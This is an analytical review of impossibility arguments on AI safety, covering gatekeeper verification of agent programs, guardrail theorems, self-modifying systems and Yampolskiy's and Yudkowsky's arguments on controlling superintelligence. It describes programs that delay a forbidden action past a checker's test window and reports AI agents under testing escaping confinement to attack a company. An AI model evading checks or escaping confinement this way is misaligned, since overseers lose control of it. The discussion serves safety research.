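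The example shows that a few lines of code can pose a very hard question, but a question about a single program is unsolved, not undecidable. Pérez-Acle writes that no rulebook can certify the program unless somebody proves the conjecture. By his own definitions this is slightly wrong, because if the conjecture is true, a rulebook that lists this program as safe makes no mistake. Nobody has a way of knowing that such a rulebook is correct, however. A sceptic who notices this has found an error in the wording that doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns rulebooks that must cover every safe program.

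### What a time limit changes

Sceptics often reply that no real program runs forever. If the rule is only that a program must not open the safe within T steps, a gatekeeper can run it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a fake safe, and see whether it opens the safe. This leaves open whether a clever gatekeeper could reach the right verdict sooner by reading the code.

Pérez-Acle proves that none can do much better on every program. Let D be a checker that is always right. Write a program that runs D on its own code and the limit T, and then does the opposite of the verdict: if D answers "permitted" it opens the safe, and if D answers "forbidden" it does nothing. If D finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps, D is wrong either way. Since D is always right, it must take too long for that. Writing t for the time D needs on this program, the theorem states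 that

c·g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

where ℓ is the length of D's input, g measures how much a program slows down when it runs another program inside itself, and c and c₀ are constants. On an ordinary model of a computer g is linear, so t must be at least some fixed fraction of T. The abstract describes this as running the program for "essentially the whole limit", which is a little stronger than the theorem, because the fraction depends on the checker.

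He also built the construction and tested eight gatekeepers against programs generated to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full limit was right at all eight limits. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Any checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them. This answers the point about finite memory better than the usual remark that the number of states is enormous, because the theorem also rules out any smarter method that would avoid the enormous search, if the checker must never be wrong and must always answer. The theorem does not cover checkers that may answer "don't know", or how long checking takes on average.

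### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

The paper does not leave the reader with only negative results. A gatekeeper usually doesn't need a verdict on every program. It needs to let through the programs it is obliged to run, which may be few, and to keep out the forbidden ones. Write O for the obligatory programs, P for all the permitted ones, and A for those the gatekeeper lets through. It does its job if

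O ⊆ A ⊆ P

and what happens to the other permitted programs doesn't matter. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, certificates for the members of A are enough.

The proof takes a few lines, and the theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions, so it is mostly useful for redirecting the reader's attention. It explains why existing tools work. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the Linux kernel, accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. In proof-carrying code, each program arrives with its own proof. The Ethereum blockchain limits the computation in every transaction. These tools are consistent with the impossibility theorem because none of them is designed to classify every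 program.

Caution of this kind also excludes safe models. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest safe list, which admits a model only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, on every possible model with three to five states. The list never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. A better list would do better on models this small, where exact checking is possible. The theorem cannot show whether any workable list for useful AI agents contains enough of the programs people want to run, and the paper leaves that question to future work on particular applications.

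### How often random programs cause trouble

Pérez-Acle used simulations to measure how often a gatekeeper that watches a program for a fixed number of steps would wrongly pass an unsafe one, which the theorems leave open. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of them were unsafe.

| Steps watched | Unsafe programs wrongly passed |
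|---|---|
| 8 | From none at length 4 to 30.2% at length 24 |
| 16 | Up to 2.9% |
| 32 | Up to 0.2% |
| 64 | Two programs in total |
| 128 or more | None |

Half the unsafe programs of any given length opened the safe within the first six steps. Longer programs took longer to open it, so no test with a fixed number of steps is enough for programs of every length, but the number of steps required grew slowly with program length.

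With the confidentiality rule, by contrast, errors remained however long the test ran. The gatekeeper wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. In the longest tests, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the gatekeeper stopped to compare them.

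Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as adversarial rather than typical, and so gives up the claim that undecidability makes gatekeeping fail in everyday use. He still claims that every gatekeeper has programs that defeat it, and that someone with a copy of the gatekeeper's code can write one. An attacker may not even need the code. If the gatekeeper tests programs for 1,000 steps but they later run for longer, a program that counts past 1,000 before it opens the safe will get through.

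The concession may be slightly too generous. The error rates leave out programs whose true behaviour the labelling method could not determine, and those are the ones most likely to be hard. Leaving them out is fair, since nobody can count errors without knowing the right answers, but it means the simulations measure how well a short test does on programs that some longer analysis could resolve.

### Disclaimers, images and previews

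Before the first theorem, Pérez-Acle lists three things he does not claim. He does not claim that finite rules are impossible, because each of his rules can be stated briefly and exactly and lacks only a checking procedure. He does not claim that deployed agents fail, and he gives no probability of harm. He also does not claim that gatekeeping is hopeless. Without these disclaimers, journalists or advocates might draw those conclusions. If the containment paper had opened with a similar list, journalists would have found it harder to cover the paper as they did.

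He later says the main theorems apply to a system only if the agent can submit any computation, with no fixed limit on its running time, the rule is about what the program does and not about its text, and every rule needs evidence that a machine can check. He also notes that deployed systems limit running time, so by this test the headline theorem does not apply to them directly, but the theorem about time limits does. Few authors give sceptics such an easy way to show that a result does not apply. An advocate who concedes early that the headline theorem does not apply directly can spend the rest of the argument on the time limit, where the evidence is better.

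For readers who would skip the mathematics, a short passage in italics before each formal statement explains what is coming and why it is plausible. Three images recur. A certificate is like a receipt. A procedure that confirms every member of a category, but may never give an answer for non-members, is like a smoke alarm. The halting problem is like watching a kettle, because waiting can show that it boils but not that it never will. A table matches the images to the formal terms, with a warning that the images are not definitions. The introduction also uses Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a familiar example of a short rulebook meant to cover everything, and notes that no proof depends on them.

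A person can see that an unplugged kettle will never boil, and a programmer can often see that a program will never stop. No method of looking works for every program, but the kettle image, though memorable, suggests that looking never works at all. The abstract contains the same error in its claim that "no safe program can be cleared for good". A program that returns the number 5 and stops is easy to clear, and the paper's own methods certified 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs as safe or unsafe. The introduction correctly states that nothing clears every safe program, and the title is also correct. Since even a careful author left the word "every" out of the abstract, a press office could easily do the same.

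### Four papers that claim more

Four other papers from 2025 and 2026 set out formal limits on AI safety. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility" against aligning AI by machine learning. Vassilev (2025) considers guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Hasan (2026) builds on Vassilev's paper in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* and asks which individual decisions a verifier can certify. Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can verify an AGI, whether it stays fixed or modifies itself.

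| Paper | Main stated assumptions | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yao | The AI is highly expressive; safety must hold on every input; society tolerates less risk as AI becomes more capable | Making AI perfectly safe through machine learning is a logical contradiction |
| Vassilev | Everything an AI system does is computation; there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, or finitely many but far too many to test | Some prompts will get past any guardrails |
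| Hasan | The verifier proves only true statements; compliant cases make up at least a fixed share of all cases at infinitely many lengths | No fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity |
| Gumbau Mezquita | An AGI can run any program and modify itself without restriction | Only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate |

A doubting reader can't rely much on peer review here, because neither these papers nor the gatekeeper paper names a journal or conference that has accepted it. Vassilev's paper is laid out like a journal article, but the space for the identifier is blank. Gumbau Mezquita calls his a preprint. Yao writes that a computer check of the main proofs is "in progress".

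The titles are a poor guide to the strength of the conclusions. Vassilev's subtitle is a question, "A Sisyphean Endeavor?", but Vassilev states in the text that robust guardrails do not exist. Yao's subtitle, "Complexity Barriers", is much milder than the abstract. Gumbau Mezquita put "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Alignment" in his title, but Pérez-Acle cites a third version of the paper, *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*. That title has neither phrase and is closer to what the theorems cover.

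#### Two arguments from program length

Vassilev and Hasan both rely on a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, and a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. Chaitin showed that every sound proof system has a threshold above which it cannot prove that any particular string has complexity that high. Suppose a system could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that some particular string has complexity above n. A program could then search through all proofs until it found one of these, and print the string. The program would consist of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large enough n, the program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proof that no program that short prints the string.

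Vassilev applies this to forbidden prompts and correctly concludes that there is some forbidden prompt for which a checker cannot prove that every program printing it is longer than n. He then concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. This does not follow, because blocking a prompt does not require knowing how long a program must be to print it. For example, a one-line filter can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", although there are infinitely many such prompts and nobody can prove which of them are highly complex. The proof also includes a search through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that some procedure can already recognise them.

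Vassilev's version for real chatbots, which accept prompts up to a maximum length, has another problem. A prompt's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the text and print it. So if n is large enough, the statement about complexity is false for every prompt the system accepts. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't prove the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove.

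Hasan correctly proves that, once n is large enough, a verifier cannot prove statements of the form "this case complies with the policy and its complexity is above n". In the corollary, Hasan drops the second half of the statement and claims that a verifier cannot certify compliance for all complex cases. But a verifier may fail to prove the combined statement only because it cannot prove the part about complexity. For example, one policy in the paper sets a minimum stopping distance for a vehicle. If a case records the vehicle's distance from an obstacle and the distance it needs to stop, a verifier can compare the two numbers, however complex the rest of the scene is.

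The recommended remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each decision, is sensible and gives the reader something constructive. But someone has to check the proofs with some fixed method, and that method is itself a verifier of the kind the corollary covers. If the corollary were true, some compliant decisions would have no proof to attach.

Both conclusions might still be right about real systems. Vassilev also argues that language is too ambiguous for any finite set of rules to catch every harmful request, and cites research in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. This is better evidence about guardrails than the theorem. A sceptic can reasonably ignore the proof because of its gap, but the gap is no reason to trust guardrails.

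#### From all programs to one changing system

Gumbau Mezquita answers several objectors in separate remarks. One remark addresses Melo and colleagues, who had argued that alignment becomes decidable for finite machines that always halt. He agrees for any single finite system but cites a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can certify every property that holds across all possible finite systems. An engineer who needs a certificate for only one machine can accept that result, so the reply depends on Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of those systems.

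His theorem about self-modification concerns a fixed rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. It follows from Rice's theorem that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change leaves its safety status the same. He draws the corollary that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing. But this treats a limit on deciding every case as a limit on each individual case, and a small example shows that the inference is invalid.

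Suppose a program is safe if it answers the input 0 with any number except 13, and Φ turns each program into a successor whose outputs are one higher. A program that always answers 12 is safe, but its successor answers 13 and is not. A program that never answers is unsafe, and so is its successor. These facts satisfy the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its safety status. But if the first program always answers 14, its successors answer 15, 16, 17 and so on, so every version is provably safe even though the behaviour never stops changing.

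Gumbau Mezquita could correctly reply that a program that counts upwards is not an AGI, but his proof of the corollary doesn't use the system's intelligence. To reach the conclusion he wants, he would need to show that no pattern of useful self-improvement is simple enough to prove safe. He does add that his result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, a caveat that many summaries of such a paper would leave out.

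#### The strongest claims

Yao makes the largest claims of the four. The paper opens with an "Enumeration Paradox", which Yao calls a closed logical loop. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule, but that teaching an AI a safety rule requires comprehensive examples of it, and producing those would require knowing the rule in every context. The premise that learning needs comprehensive examples is weak, because machine learning is useful for the very reason that a system trained on some cases often handles new ones correctly. Such systems also often fail on new cases, which is a serious safety problem, but an empirical rather than a logical one.

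The geometric pillar, one of five, is supposed to show that safe neural networks have zero volume among all possible networks, so that training would almost never find one. A network counts as safe if its safety margin is at least some number ε. Yao notes in the proof that the margin changes continuously with the network's parameters. A network with a margin strictly above ε therefore has only safe networks in its immediate neighbourhood, which gives the safe set positive volume. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change can push the margin below ε, but this is false for such a network. The paper supports the result with an experiment in which 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a looser safety standard. This may show that safety is rare in that setting, but a set of zero volume would have produced none.

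The computational argument is sounder. Given a logical formula, one can build a policy that behaves safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. Checking that the policy is always safe then means checking that the formula is always true. Researchers know of no efficient general method for doing this, and most believe none exists. According to the abstract, the result holds "even for non-zero error tolerances". But for m-bit inputs, the proof requires a tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ, which is too small to allow even one bad input.

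Yao argues that society will demand an error rate of about one in a billion, and that this rate falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. By the proof's threshold, it falls there only if inputs have at most 29 bits, which gives fewer than 540 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. For more complex systems, about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, if the tests resemble real use. Yao points out in the statistical pillar that nobody can run such tests for rare disasters. That is a good practical argument, but it is about data rather than computational complexity.

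The paper's tone also varies. Yao describes the five pillars as "an airtight case", but later introduces their implications with "This is not a declaration of impossibility". In the closing pages, Yao offers a series of "killer arguments" and compares AI development to criminal negligence. These are unlikely to persuade a sceptic who has found the error in the geometric proof. That reader may also stop before reaching the most persuasive part of the paper, a short reply to the objection that worst cases rarely matter.

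In that reply, Yao grants that programmers use methods with terrible worst cases, such as the sorting algorithm Quicksort, because those cases seldom come up. Yao argues that a highly capable AI is different because it searches for whatever best serves its objective. If the objective is even slightly wrong, the search will tend to find the rare inputs where the safeguards fail, and a more capable system will find more of them. Unlike the gatekeeper simulations, this argument gives a reason to expect adversarial programs even without a human attacker. But it depends on a claim about how advanced AI will behave, which none of the five pillars proves.

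## Arguments advocates use beyond the proofs

A theorem about computer programs does not settle whether governments should ban superintelligence, so advocates of a ban also use informal arguments that require no mathematics. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has used most of them. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) concluded that people cannot permanently control a superintelligence because no safe design exists. He called this common sense in a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He added that it had taken him almost a decade to see it, and that he still publishes proofs for people who remain unconvinced.

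### The perpetual safety machine

In that interview Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. He had made the same comparison in 2024, as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* records. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A safe superintelligence would have to run forever without one serious mistake, while it rewrites itself, learns from new data and deals with hostile people.
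2. No complex software has ever managed this.
3. So a "perpetual safety machine" is impossible, just as a perpetual motion machine is.

Physicists reject perpetual motion machines without inspecting their parts because every design must obey the laws of thermodynamics. The same reasoning would rule out safe superintelligence only if it had to break a law that is equally general and well tested. A long record of failure is not enough. In a 2022 paper, Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, on heavier-than-air flight, useful nuclear energy and a trip to the Moon, all of which once looked impossible. An advocate can respond with goals that people sought for centuries and never reached, but neither set of examples shows whether AI can be controlled.

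Yampolskiy's candidate for the missing law is the "law of requisite variety", which W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, proved and compared to the conservation of energy. Suppose a regulator has r possible responses to d possible disturbances, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the regulator cannot keep the number of possible outcomes below d/r. With 100 disturbances and ten responses, at least ten outcomes remain possible. Yampolskiy combines this with a related theorem about regulators needing a model of what they regulate, and argues that people cannot control a system too complex for them to model.

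Ashby's law assumes that a single response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, and this condition often fails. A locked door produces the same outcome for every burglar who lacks a key, so one response deals with thousands of disturbances. Many outcomes can also count as safe, and the law is an obstacle only when the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses is larger than the number of acceptable outcomes. The law may well limit some schemes for controlling AI, but it does not rule out all of them as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion.

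An advocate can argue from time alone, without the physics. If a system has a 1% chance of catastrophic failure every year, its chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and of surviving five centuries, below 1%. Any fixed annual risk makes failure nearly certain over a long enough period. But the risk may not stay fixed. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2%, even over infinite time. Yudkowsky allowed for this in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, where he said an impossibility proof would have to show that no AI could keep its cumulative probability of failure low over many rounds of self-modification. Yampolskiy's paper does not show this.

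On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Fridman asked Yampolskiy whether it would help that AI improves in small steps. Yampolskiy replied that people had made every large language model do something its developers did not intend. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from unintended behaviour to the destruction of civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that the damage a system does is proportionate to its capabilities. This is a good reason to expect later failures to be worse. It doesn't show that they will be as frequent, since engineers take more care over a reactor than over a toaster. The comparison with perpetual motion depends on how frequent the failures are.

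### Who has to prove what

In 2022 Yampolskiy argued that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it. Since nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, he placed the burden of proof on those who say control is possible. He added that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is possible in theory could definitively refute him.

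The claim about normal practice is doubtful. Mathematicians looked for a fast and certain test for prime numbers for decades before three computer scientists in India found one in 2002, and nobody had proved beforehand that it existed. The larger objection is that "no safe design exists" is itself a very strong claim. As Yudkowsky says in the passage about flight and the Moon, it covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and one counterexample would refute it. When neither side has a proof, the question is open. Yampolskiy acknowledges this near the start of the paper, where he writes that nobody knows the status of the control problem with any confidence. By the conclusion he is saying that a controlled superintelligence cannot exist, and an appeal to the burden of proof does not justify that stronger statement.

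The dispute is easier to follow once the claims are separated, because different people owe the argument for each.

| Claim | Who owes the argument | If nobody supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| People can control a superintelligence | Whoever asserts it | The question stays open |
| People cannot control a superintelligence | Whoever asserts it | The question stays open |
| It is acceptable to build one now | Whoever wants to build it | Nobody should build it yet |

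Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that an AI developer, like the maker of any other product, should have to show that the product is safe. He supports this with a version of the precautionary principle that calls for measures against serious or irreversible harm even if the harm is unlikely. An advocate who argues this way doesn't need an impossibility theorem, only the premise that nobody has shown the system to be safe, which many sceptics of the theorems would accept.

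This strong version of the precautionary principle forbids too much, though, because a ban on superintelligence might also cause irreversible harm if the AI would have stopped a pandemic. Sceptics can cite Yampolskiy himself, who writes in the same paper that a safe superintelligence could be a solution to all the other threats to humanity's survival. His best reply is that the two harms differ in kind, because a delayed cure still arrives, though too late for some people, while nobody recovers from extinction. He also said on The Great Simplification that narrow systems, each built for one kind of task, could supply the medical and economic benefits without the danger. How much they could supply is an empirical question, and the case for precaution is weaker if they could supply little.

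How much proof the builder must provide also matters. Yampolskiy asks for a demonstration that the AI will be safe regardless of how capable it is, what it learns, how long people use it, or what they use it for. He says nobody could show this even for a pit bull. A standard that no evidence could meet amounts to a permanent ban. An advocate may have good reasons for wanting a ban, but should argue for it openly. A sceptic who accepts a reasonable-sounding safety test and then finds that nothing can pass it has grounds to feel misled.

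### Years without a solution

Some advocates take what forecasters call the outside view, judging AI control by the record of work on it rather than by the technical details. Researchers have worked on the problem for years without agreeing on a path to a solution, and each proposed fix tends to reveal further problems. These advocates conclude that the problem is probably unsolvable.

Yampolskiy wrote in 2022 that nobody had a control mechanism that would scale to superintelligence, or even an idea for a prototype. He called the difficulty "fractal", because researchers who look more closely at any part of it find just as many problems as before. In 2026 he said on The Great Simplification podcast that he knew of no proposed solution, only guardrails that stop a system from using certain words or discussing certain topics.

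Yampolskiy's own 2022 paper makes the last claim hard to defend, because it discusses several proposals, including Stuart Russell's idea of building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Yampolskiy thinks these proposals will fail, and he presumably meant that nobody has shown any of them to work on a superintelligence. But a listener who knows the research will think the claim is false, and may discount what follows.

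Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on AI alignment, made the best objection, and Yampolskiy quotes it. Clean algorithmic problems, Christiano says, usually turn out to be solvable within ten years or provably impossible, and early failures say little about which. A short calculation shows when they would say more. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the problem is impossible, and let s be the chance that researchers would have solved it by now if it were solvable. Given that they have not, the probability that it is impossible is

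1/(2 − s)

A reader might start out 50% confident that the problem is unsolvable. If researchers had a 90% chance of solving it by now, assuming it was solvable, their failure is strong evidence and should raise that confidence to 91%. If they had a 10% chance, it should rise to only 53%. A low chance seems more realistic because, for most of its history, AI safety has been a small field trying to control systems that did not yet exist. Yudkowsky, who is far from optimistic, said he would feel relaxed about the problem if people had 200 years and no penalty for failing.

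An advocate can reply that the pattern of failure matters more than how long it has lasted. One might expect a solvable problem's list of difficulties to get shorter as people work on it, but in AI safety the list seems to get longer. This is better evidence, but computer security has shown the same pattern for decades, and people can still bank online because most breaches are survivable. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that after an ordinary hack you get a new password and a new credit card, but with a superintelligence you get only one chance.

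### How safe is safe enough

The argument that probably matters most to advocates builds on the claim about one chance. They argue that a single failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone, and that every security system eventually fails. They conclude that anything short of perfect safety is inadequate, so nobody should build a superintelligence. In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy writes that, where humanity's existence is at risk, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

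Perfect safety is easy to prove impossible if it is defined strictly enough. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. Under this definition, a proof that people cannot predict everything an AI does also proves that complete control is impossible, even if the AI is harmless.

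Yampolskiy's paper gives a short proof that a person cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof concerns exact predictions of particular decisions, and Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical prediction may still be possible. Verifying many safety properties does not require exact predictions. For example, the owner of a strong chess program can be sure that it will not move a rook diagonally, even though the owner cannot predict its next move without being able to play as well as it does.

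The other half of Haider's definition requires safety in all possible scenarios, a standard that no bridge or medicine meets. Ashby made a similar point about regulators that respond only to errors, such as thermostats. They can never hold a room at exactly the right temperature, because without an error they would have nothing to respond to, but they still heat houses well enough.

Haider draws a moderate conclusion, recommending that people give up on absolute control, accept a small error rate, monitor AI systems while they run and keep humans involved in decisions. Yampolskiy agrees that complete control is impossible, but he told The Great Simplification that even a pause would not be enough and that the world needs a permanent ban. Accepting the impossibility claim therefore does not settle which policy to adopt. They disagree about how much risk is tolerable, and neither gives a figure.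 Yampolskiy was less strict in 2022, when he ended his paper by saying that researchers can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts and that this is much better than doing nothing. When his interviewer, Nate Hagens, suggested in 2026 that for him "safer" was like "half pregnant", Yampolskiy answered that safer measures buy time.

Advocates can make a strong case without demanding perfect safety. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone yet to be born. Someone who accepts that figure has reason to demand extremely reliable safeguards, and can then discuss whether one in a million would be low enough. Yampolskiy makes a worse argument in *AI Risk Skepticism*, where he multiplies a tiny probability of disaster by "the infinite value of the Universe". If the stakes are infinite, every policy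 with any chance of affecting human survival has infinite weight, including policies that speed up AI to prevent some other disaster, so the calculation no longer favours any of them.

A sceptic can also apply the perfection standard to the ban. A permanent ban has to hold in every country, forever, against people who would gain by breaking it. If no safeguard can last forever, the ban cannot either. The advocate can reasonably reply that a breach of the ban would not be fatal in itself. Inspectors could discover a secret project and stop it before it succeeded, and the people hiding it would be no more intelligent than the inspectors. But an advocate who gives this reply concedes that an imperfect safeguard can be good enough when there is time to recover. The two sides are then arguing about whether people could recover from a failure of advanced AI.

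Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification that people have never managed to make a safe human being, but a group can restrain one person because everyone has roughly the same power and intelligence. A superintelligence, he argues, would remove that balance. This answers an objection in the survey he wrote with Brcic, that his uncontrollability proof would apply equally to controlling a human. But it also makes his case depend on the gap in power rather than on the proof.

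He added that an AI may now be dangerous even during testing. He said the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, confirmed his 2012 prediction that AI would escape from any confinement. The attack is evidence that one leading company did not contain its systems properly, but it cannot show that every form of confinement will fail. People also recovered from it, so this failure left them a second chance.

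### Extreme difficulty without impossibility

Yudkowsky reaches a conclusion about as grim as Yampolskiy's without claiming impossibility or demanding perfection. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He said at the start that he would accept an AI that could carry out a very powerful engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for provable alignment or absolute certainty that the AI would kill nobody. He also said that none of the problems he listed was impossible to solve in principle. He thought that if people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple methods that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

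Yudkowsky argues that aligning a powerful AI is difficult because people have no textbook for it and may not get a second attempt. Scientists usually learn from failed experiments, but he expects the first serious failure with a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone, including the experimenters. Meanwhile, less careful groups would be close to building their own.

None of the usual replies to the theorems answers this argument. Yudkowsky never claimed that perfect methods were necessary, so it doesn't matter that engineers choose which programs to write, that computers have finite memory or that approximate methods work well. But the argument depends on how AI will develop. A sceptic who expects many survivable failures before any fatal one can reject it, and Yudkowsky would have to answer with evidence about AI systems. He also disagreed with Yampolskiy about the remedy. Yampolskiy says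 that not building something is easy, whereas Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only gain time unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

Yudkowsky had earlier distinguished two senses of "impossible": a proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". He said that he had only ever used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy quotes this distinction and says he is aiming for a proof. Yet he lists Yudkowsky's remark that "Friendly AI is impossible" among statements against controllability. He also quotes the same essay in his section on people who think control is possible, because Yudkowsky also says in it that the problem is "not truly impossible". A reader who sees only the list would think Yudkowsky supports a claim he rejects.

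### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's 2022 paper also has a proof of its own, which requires no computer science. He distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that they would benefit from a workout.

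Yampolskiy argues against explicit control by imagining an AI that is given the order "Disobey!" The AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys, so it is out of control. He concludes that safe explicit control is impossible.

Write d for the order "disobey this order", and O(d) for the statement that the AI does what d says. To do what d says is to fail to do what d says, so

O(d) if and only if not O(d)

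which is a contradiction. Yampolskiy uses only half of it. By the same reasoning, an AI that disobeys has done what the person asked, as Haider says when she repeats the argument, so one could just as well conclude that the AI always complies. Nothing the AI does could count as carrying out the order or as failing to. Yampolskiy says that this is different from asking for a four-sided triangle. For someone who wants to control the system, though, the result is the same, and nobody thinks a draughtsman is out of control because he cannot draw one.

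The argument does show that no system can carry out every order a person can put into words. This has no bearing on safety, because an AI can respond to a contradictory order by doing nothing and reporting the contradiction. The paradox also disappears if the system accepts only certain orders, as a car with a brake pedal does. Haider's example of explicit control, a filter that removes social media posts containing particular words, shows this by accident. The filter cannot receive an order to disobey. If someone posts such an order, the filter checks its words against a list, as it does with any other post.

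The comparison they both draw with Gödel does not help their argument. Gödel's sentence amounts to the claim that a certain formal system cannot prove that very sentence. If the system is consistent, the sentence is true but unprovable in that system, which is not a contradiction. The order to disobey is much closer to "this sentence is false", which has no consistent reading.

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, because one with the same values would be of little use. But a patient consults a doctor who shares the goal of curing the illness and knows more about how to do it. Yampolskiy gives only one sentence to implicit and aligned control, the two kinds most people would want, arguing that they trade control against safety and guarantee neither. The car on the motorway shows that the trade-off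 is real, but a good taxi driver also deals with it, and the lack of a guarantee again raises the question of how much risk to accept.

von Wendt and Ellen summarised the 2022 paper for an online forum where many readers already worry about AI, and they featured the order to disobey prominently. One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence poses severe problems, but said the arguments were mostly about unusual meanings of words and proved nothing about impossibility. The commenter also complained that the paper discussed two extremes and dismissed everything in between. Linda Linsefors, who gave the authors feedback, thought the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. She expected it to make people less interested in Yampolskiy's work. Two readers are only slight evidence of how sceptics respond,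 but both criticised the quality of the argument, and the commenter already accepted that AI is dangerous.

### Yampolskiy's account of his sceptics

Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* sorts people who doubt AI risk into six types. Some have no relevant expertise, and some are experts in AI but not in its safety. Some belong to sceptics' organisations and doubt by habit. Others have not read the literature, or have met only weak versions of the arguments. The rest have a conflict of interest or a psychological bias. Several of these types surely exist, but none includes an expert who has read the best version of an argument and found a mistake in it. Yampolskiy seems to think such experts are rare, since he writes that a sharp mind would find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced.

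Yampolskiy also sorts the objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Most are about whether AI is dangerous at all, for example that superintelligence is too far away or that people could always turn it off. Two deal with impossibility results. One is that safety research is a waste of effort because control is impossible, to which he replies that "not trying is the first step towards failure". The other is that theoretical impossibility results may not translate into practical problems, and that publishing them could reduce funding or discourage new researchers. He replies that this is no argument against AI risk research in general. Even if he is right, this reply does not address the scope gap, the most common objection to the theorems.

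The paper's use of "skeptic" can confuse readers of this debate. Yampolskiy defines an "AI safety skeptic" as someone who accepts that AI is risky but doubts that anyone can make it safe. By that definition, he and other advocates of impossibility are the sceptics.

Yampolskiy's main remedy for doubt is education, and he also passes on other researchers' advice. Seth Baum, who has written about misinformation on superintelligence, recommends educating prominent people, building expert consensus and making it visible, warning audiences about misinformation in advance, and avoiding polarising ideas. Baum also suggests damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation. A separate list of good practices for general audiences includes letting listeners think through the effects of human-level AI for themselves, mentioning credible people and earlier technological risks, and avoiding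 science fiction and overly vivid disasters. Yampolskiy himself suggests, among other things, that juries of scientists from other fields judge the evidence for a particular claim. This is a good idea for impossibility arguments, since a logician with no stake in AI could check whether a conclusion follows. He also says that safety researchers must be uncompromising if they want to shift the range of acceptable opinion. That may work in politics, but it conflicts with the careful concessions that technical readers look for.

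Yampolskiy repeatedly compares people who doubt AI risk to climate change deniers, and the AI industry to the tobacco and oil companies that misled the public about their products. The industry comparison has some value because AI companies stand to lose money if governments restrict them, which is relevant when judging their reassurances. He softens the comparisons by calling sceptics smart and ethical, admitting his own interest as a safety researcher, and saying that "skepticism" is a fairer word than "denial" for doubts about future superintelligence because the evidence is weaker.

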